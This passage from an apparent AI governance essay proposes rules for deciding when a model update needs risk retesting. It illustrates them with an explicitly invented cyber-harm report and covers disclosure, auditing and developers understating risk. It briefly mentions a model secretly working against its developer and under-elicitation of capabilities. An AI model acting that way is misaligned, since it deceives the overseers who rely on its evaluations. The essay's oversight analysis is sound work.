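| Targeted retest | Neither of the other rows applies | Tests again the inputs that drive the change, then applies the rule once more |
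| Full reassessment | Any of these holds: the chance of a rise above 25% is more than half; expected harm is over the limit; the update makes a new kind of harm possible | Repeats the whole assessment before release |

The condition about new kinds of harm comes from the nuclear rule on changes, and a developer can apply it without numbers. Each update should get only one retest, in line with the FDA's limit on repeat tests. If the retest is inconclusive, a full reassessment follows.

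The figures 5%, 25% and one half are choices about how much risk to tolerate, so by the committee's argument, elected ministers should set them. A regulator more worried about missing dangers could require a full reassessment when the chance of a 25% rise passed one in five.

### An illustration: the report on one update

The update in the cyber example multiplied attackers' success rate by about 1.5. Every event and figure in this report is invented.

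| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| What changed | Version 4.3 is to replace version 4.2 after further training on code. Tools, filters and computing budget per answer stay the same. |
| Estimate and interval before | Expected harm of $36 million a year; 90% interval $0.7–140 million |
| Estimate and interval after | Expected harm of $55 million a year; 90% interval $1–214 million |
| Interval of the change | Harm multiplied by 1.5; 90% interval 1.08–2.08; 98% chance of some increase |
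| Inputs that drive the level | Loss per successful attack (56% of the variance of log harm), success rate (25%), number of attempts (19%) |
| Inputs that drive the change | The update's effect on the success rate. The old success rate, the loss and the number of attempts cancel out. |
| Assumptions tested and failed | Failed: criminals make 100 attempts a year whatever their success rate. If attempts rise in proportion, the multiplier is 2.25 and expected harm is $88 million. Failed: victims' defences stay the same. If they cancel half the extra harm, the multiplier is 1.25 and expected harm is $46 million. Held: attempts and success rate are uncorrelated. A correlation of 0.5 gives $73 million but the same multiplier. |
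| Break-even value | Expected harm is exactly at the limit if the update raises it by 38%, or if the median loss per success is $4.5 million instead of $5 million. |
| Total change since the last full assessment | Harm multiplied by 1.58 over three updates; 90% interval 1.13–2.20; 87% chance of a rise above 25% |
| Decision | Full reassessment before release. Version 4.2 stays in use. |
| Next trigger | For version 4.2: more than 138 attempts a year, a new kind of attack, a serious incident, or 26 weeks since the last full assessment, whichever comes first |

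An assumption fails here if a plausible alternative would move expected harm across the limit or the multiplier outside its interval. A failed assumption may still be true, but the developer cannot rely on the result without further evidence for it.

The update needs a full reassessment on two grounds, because expected harm is over the limit and harm has probably risen by more than 25%. A slightly smaller loss per attack or better defences would remove the first ground. Neither would remove the second, since the loss per attack cancels out and a multiplier of 1.25 on top of the earlier 5% still makes a rise above 25% more likely than not.

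The correlation test also covers version 4.2, which is already in use. If criminals' attempts and success rate have a correlation of 0.5, this version causes about $48 million of expected harm, only $2 million below the limit. A regulator could reasonably ask for better evidence on that correlation now.

During the full reassessment, the developer could look for ways to make the update acceptable. For example, a better filter that prevented a quarter of the harm would reduce the $55 million to about $41 million. The developer would have to test the filter against people trying to get around it. A new full assessment would then become the reference for later updates.

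### An update with an unchanged best guess

Now suppose the developer makes a different change to version 4.2, altering the final stage of training. The hacking tests are saturated, so they show no difference. Experts' best guess is that the success rate stays the same, but they give a 90% probability that it is between 0.44 and 2.28 times the old rate.

Median harm stays at $10 million, but expected harm rises from $36 million to $41 million. Counting the earlier 5%, there is a 36% chance that harm has risen by more than 25% since the last full assessment. The rule requires a targeted retest because this probability is too high for no action and too low for a full reassessment.

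The retest would use harder hacking tasks that the old version often fails. It would leave out criminals' attempts and the loss per attack, since the update doesn't affect them. If the new tasks narrowed the range to 0.86–1.16 with the same best guess, the chance of a rise above 25% would fall to about 3%, and the developer could release the update. If they raised the best guess to 1.2, that chance would exceed one half, and the developer would do a full reassessment.

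Uncertainty alone can also trigger a full reassessment. If the experts' range ran from about a quarter to four times the old rate, expected harm would exceed $50 million even if the best guess had not changed. A developer that neglects its tests therefore faces more work under this rule, which it can avoid by gathering better evidence.

### False precision

Ziosi and colleagues point out that risk management standards include a warning that numerical scores can mislead by compressing uncertainty. Participants at the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe worried that adding detail to a model with poor data would create a false sense of accuracy. The $36 million in the example depends on invented inputs, and a real developer's inputs might not be much more reliable.

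The sorting rule depends much less on that figure than on the multiplier. If the experts were overconfident and the multiplier's range were really 0.66–3.4 instead of 1.08–2.08, the chance of a rise above 25% would fall only from 87% to 68%, and the result would be the same. The report could then give the level as a rough band, such as tens of millions of dollars, without affecting the second ground.

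For some risks, a developer has no basis even for a multiplier. For example, nobody has a defensible figure for how much an update changes the chance that a model secretly works against its developer. The developer can still report what changed, which assumptions failed and what would change its mind, and it can give the estimate in words if it defines them. The regulator would have to rely mostly on the condition about new kinds of harm to decide which updates need retesting, and a targeted retest is the sensible default in doubtful cases.

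Jackson and colleagues add that the evidence should match its purpose. A rough or lower-bound estimate may be enough to choose between two safeguards, but a developer may need conservative assumptions and an upper bound to show that a system stays below a limit.

### Fast release schedules

Filing such a report for every release could slow a developer down. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), which concerns AI systems used by US government agencies, argues that a full process for every minor adjustment would freeze deployment. It proposes that agencies update their documentation and give notice only after material changes, with stricter requirements for more significant changes. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) also warns that companies may rush their reports or complete them improperly if reportable changes are frequent.

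Suppose a developer makes 15 updates in a year. Ten need only a record, which takes half a day, four need a five-day retest, and one needs a full assessment of 20 working days. The total is 45 working days, compared with 300 if every update needed a full assessment. These durations are guesses, but any similar mix of updates would also save a lot of time. Most of the report can also be reused from one update to the next, because the estimates of loss per attack and number of attempts need revising only if the evidence about them changes.

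Speed matters most when an update is a safety fix, such as OpenAI's late-night change to GPT-4o's instructions. A regulator should let developers restore an earlier version or tighten a safeguard immediately and file the report afterwards.

Outside auditors face the same difficulty, since a yearly audit can go out of date within weeks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes checking each safety claim as often as the system or process it describes changes. An auditor might then check a filter's settings continuously but review the company's decision-making once or twice a year.

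### Estimates bent to fit a limit

A limit gives developers a reason to understate their risk estimates. In the example, lowering the median loss by a tenth would bring the update under the limit. The 25% condition is harder to evade. To avoid a full reassessment, the developer would have to claim that the update multiplies harm by less than about 1.19, when its tests suggest 1.5. To qualify for no action with the same uncertainty, it would have to claim that the update reduces harm by about 15%. An outside group could test both versions and show either claim to be false.

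That protection needs outsiders who are free to disagree. Ziosi and colleagues note that in many so-called external assessments, the developer chooses and pays the assessor and may be able to block negative findings. Workshop participants thought that no organisation should both provide services to a developer and audit it. Access is another obstacle, because Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine providers they examined have terms of service that restrict benchmarking or forbid some competitive uses in ways that may discourage testing. They propose a legal safe harbour for benchmarking in the public interest.

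A developer can also change the risk limit instead of the estimate. *Silent Revision* (2026), which examined changes in developers' safety frameworks, describes one framework under which the company would not release a model rated "high" risk. A later version allows release if mitigations reduce the risk to that of a model rated moderate or lower. The company disclosed the change, but disclosure does not prevent such changes. If a regulator sets the limits, or at least requires that a new limit apply only to later updates, a company cannot loosen a limit because a particular model has crossed it.

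Under-elicitation is harder to catch, because even the developer may not know about it. The best check is to compare old reports with what happened later. A developer whose multipliers repeatedly turned out too low should have to add the typical error to its next estimate.

### What attackers could learn

A detailed report could show criminals which step of an attack an update makes easier, or how a company looks for dishonest staff. The usual solution is tiered disclosure, which gives each audience a different amount of detail. Participants in the workshop supported sharing general findings widely and reserving detailed scenarios and parameters for trusted technical bodies. Delaney and colleagues similarly recommend putting information about insider threats in a confidential annex for regulators, while a public summary covers the risk of models misbehaving on their own.

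| Reader | What the reader would get from the illustrated report |
|---|---|
| The public | The version's identifier, a general description of the change, the multiplier with its interval, the total change, the decision and the next review date |
| The regulator | The complete report, including expected harm, failed assumptions and break-even values |
| A trusted technical body | The regulator's copy, plus the test tasks, the attack steps that became easier and access to both versions |

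The public version is useful even without the sensitive details. A journalist could combine the multipliers from a year's reports, or notice that a company had skipped a review date. But the public could not check whether the multipliers were right and would have to rely on the technical body. That body would therefore need to publish a summary of its findings.

Jackson and colleagues report that workshop participants thought a risk model's structure was often more useful to others than its exact parameter values, which are more sensitive and transfer less well between settings. A developer could therefore disclose that its estimate depends mostly on the loss per attack, but keep private the success rate it assumes for each step.

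A company that describes a dangerous scenario before it has a fix may fear that its report will be used against it in court, even if the report is kept secret from attackers. The workshop participants suggested legal protection for developers that disclose such scenarios in good faith, since developers otherwise have strong reasons to leave them out. A sensible version would protect the act of reporting but leave the developer liable for harm from a system it released after learning of the danger.
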